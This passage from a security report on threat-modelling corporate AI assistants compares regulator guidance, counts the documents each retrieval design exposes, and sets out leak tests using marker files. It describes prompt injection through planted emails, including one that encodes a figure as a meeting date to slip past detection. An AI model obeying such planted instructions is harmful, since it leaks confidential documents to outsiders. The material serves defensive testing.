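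ANSSI and David C differ in a similar way over automatic actions. ANSSI forbids AI systems from carrying out critical actions, such as bank transactions, without human approval. It also wants organisations to limit or ban automatic actions when the system handles uncontrolled input such as email. David C's rule is stricter because the model loses its privileged tools as soon as it reads an outsider's text, even with human approval. The rule would cover a search of confidential files, which ANSSI would probably not class as a critical action.

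NIST has not finished its detailed advice. The project behind the draft by Megas and colleagues is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, and its web page still lists the status as reviewing comments. NIST's COSAiS project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans sets of controls for language-model assistants and for agents under this second project, but by 20 October 2026 it had released only an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

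A firm can use two community resources to name attacks and check that its threat model has not left out a type. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, publishes a top ten of risks for language-model applications. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, weaknesses in embeddings and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it needs. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and Megas and colleagues recommend it for information about threats. Which documents an attack would reach depends on the firm's own permissions and connections, which neither resource covers.

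A sample threat model in *LLM Adoption* shows how easily location can be left out. Cervigni built it from OWASP's ten categories, with help from generative AI, for a system on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It adds three threats, two of which concern data crossing borders and data stored by Azure's features. But it records most hosting details as assumptions, such as that Azure keeps each customer's prompts away from other customers. That assumption may be correct, but a firm that moved the model elsewhere would have to notice that it no longer applied.

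Cervigni also gives prompt injection a fixed severity of 9.8 out of 10. The score is the same whether the assistant can read one document or every document, so a firm cannot use it to choose between two designs.

### Counting what each design exposes

A firm can compare designs by counting what they expose. Suppose each of the invented firm's 2,000 sensitive documents has 20 intended readers, and that 5% of the documents, or 100, are open to all staff by mistake. The count covers every pairing of a sensitive document with an employee who can get its content through the assistant but should not. If G(d) is the set of employees who can get document d this way and I(d) is the set of intended readers, the total is:

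N = Σ |G(d) \ I(d)|

For each document, the formula counts the people in G(d) who are not in I(d), then adds up the results. A document that everyone can reach has 1,000 − 20 = 980 unintended readers.

| Design | Documents with unintended readers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared index without permission checks | 2,000 | 2,000 × 980 = 1,960,000 |
| Search filtered by each user's permissions | 100 | 100 × 980 = 98,000 |
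| Same filter, with oversharing cut to 0.5% | 10 | 10 × 980 = 9,800 |

The filter removes 95% of the pairs, and the clean-up then removes 90% of those left. Without the filter, the clean-up would leave the total at 1,960,000.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. With the 16% that Concentric AI reported for business-critical data, the filtered search would expose 320 × 980 = 313,600 pairs.

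If the firm fine-tuned one model on all 2,000 documents and let everyone use it, the cautious starting point would again be 1,960,000. ANSSI advises organisations to assume that anyone with access to a trained model could reach its training data. Experiments have extracted much less than that from most models, but the firm would need to test its own model before using a lower figure.

These pairs describe insiders. For an outsider who hijacks an assistant through a planted email, the firm has to count the documents the assistant can open. An average employee is an intended reader of 2,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 40 sensitive documents. The 100 overshared documents probably include two of those, so the employee can also open 98 that were not meant for them.

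| Assistant's access | Sensitive documents a hijacker could reach |
|---|---|
| One employee's permissions, 5% overshared | 40 + 98 = 138 |
| One employee's permissions, 0.5% overshared | About 50 |
| Service account that reads everything | 2,000 |
| Recipient rule, replying to an outsider who may read none | 0 |

Cleaning up permissions cuts the insiders' count by 90% but the hijacker's by only 64%, because the employee still needs the 40 documents for work. No permission review can bring the hijacker's count below 40 unless the firm also restricts what the assistant may use.

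The zero in the last row applies only when the outsider counts as a recipient. If the employee is the only intended reader of the answer, all 138 documents remain accessible.

The most attractive targets can open far more documents than the average employee. A director who is an intended reader of 600 documents could open about 670, almost five times the average of 138. An attacker can also email many people at once. If 50 employees' assistants followed the planted instructions, and intended readers were spread evenly across the firm, the attacker could reach about 1,300 of the 2,000 documents. The real number would probably be lower, because people in one department tend to read the same files. It would still be far above 138, so the single-employee figure is not the worst case for a firm that gives every employee a personal assistant.

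### What the numbers leave out

The count gives every pair equal weight. A canteen contract and a redundancy plan each add 980 pairs if they are open to everyone, though only the redundancy plan is likely to cause serious harm. The firm could give each document a value and multiply its pairs by that value, or it could count its 50 most damaging documents separately. The second method takes less work and uses fewer invented numbers.

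It also ignores likelihood. Most of the 98,000 pairs will never lead to a disclosure, because most employees will never ask a question that brings up the document. A hijacker searches deliberately for valuable material, so 138 documents within a hijacker's reach could be a greater danger than thousands of pairs inside the firm. The two tables use different units, so adding them together would be meaningless. Firms have little evidence for estimating either probability, so the counts are better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

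Derived copies are also missing, and they can undo an apparent improvement. Suppose the firm has cut oversharing to 0.5%, and five developers can read every debugging trace. If the traces eventually contain passages from all 2,000 documents, each developer can read passages from about 1,950 documents they could not otherwise open. This adds 5 × 1,950 = 9,750 pairs to the existing 9,800, almost doubling the total. Deleting traces after a week would reduce the number with much less work than another round of permission reviews.

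Finally, the count includes only the firm's own staff. If the model moves from the firm's machines to a provider's, the provider's administrators and anyone who breaks into its servers could then see the text, but the count stays the same. The threat model has to record these people separately.

### Testing the result

A threat model describes what should happen, so the firm needs to check it against the running system. nccdavid recommends giving testers the design documents, the language model's standing instructions and a list of connected systems, because testing from outside is slow and the language model's answers vary. The firm can derive four kinds of test from the drawing.

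The first uses planted marker documents. The firm writes several harmless files, each with an invented project name and a made-up figure that appear nowhere else, and stores them under different permissions, such as one for the legal team, one for personnel and one for the directors. A marker that appears in the wrong place is clear evidence of a leak. With a real document, the testers might wonder whether the model had guessed the content or found it in another file.

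Testers should look for the markers in the search results, caches and debugging traces as well as in the answers. A model may receive a forbidden passage and not mention it, so checking only the answers could miss a broken filter. The firm can also delete one of the files and search for its marker a day later to find out which copies survived.

Next, testers ask the same questions under different roles. A lawyer, a buyer, a new employee and somebody who lost access that morning should get different results, and the firm should write down the results it expects beforehand. The order matters because a buyer who asks after the lawyer may get the lawyer's answer. The fault is then probably in a cache, and a test with only the buyer would have missed it.

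The expected results should come from the list of intended readers. If they came from the access control lists, an overshared file would pass the test.

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference model for governing AI systems, suggests a minimum record for each retrieval: the query, the identity behind it, the decision to allow, deny or redact, the reason, and the sources with their versions. ANSSI adds that logs should keep the user's question separate from the text the software finally sent to the model. With both records, a tester can tell whether a leak began in the search, in the assembly of the context window or in the answer. These logs are derived copies too, so the firm has to protect them.

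The third kind of test checks outbound traffic. Testers email the firm from an outside account with instructions for the assistant to pass on a marker. An employee then uses the assistant normally, and the testers check whether the marker leaves. They need to monitor the receiving end as well as the firm's network, because data can leave through a vendor's servers, as it did in several of the Copilot attacks.

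A search for the marker's exact text would also miss a figure encoded as a meeting date, so for the recipient rule, testers should check whether the marker document entered the context window, not whether its content appears in the draft. David C advises logging failed tool calls too, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failures may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

The last kind is repetition. The firm should rerun the tests after each new connector, model update or large change in permissions. Megas and colleagues note that the effect of a change to a model can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. ANSSI recommends reviewing an AI tool's access rights as soon as the organisation switches it on and then regularly, for example monthly, in case an update has altered them. A firm that keeps its markers in place and automates the questions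 can repeat most of this work overnight.

How much a pass proves depends on the control. A permission filter is ordinary software and should treat the same request the same way every time, so a pass is good evidence for the roles and documents tested. It provides little evidence about a site with an unusual permission structure that was left out of the test, so the markers should also go into the messiest parts of the document store.

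A pass is much weaker evidence about whether the model will resist a planted instruction. If 300 independent attempts produce no leak, attacks could still succeed up to about 1% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. A fixed set of test emails also doesn't cover real attackers who adapt their methods. The Decoder reports that BSI sees no single complete solution to attacks hidden in content, so a pass is not a good reason to give the assistant more access.

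The firm can't test some entries in the threat model. It can plant a marker in a prompt to an outside provider and watch for anyone using it, as Dragos did, but somebody could read the prompt without using the marker. For those entries, the firm has to record what it relies on instead, such as a contract, an auditor's report or an attestation, and the date somebody last checked it.
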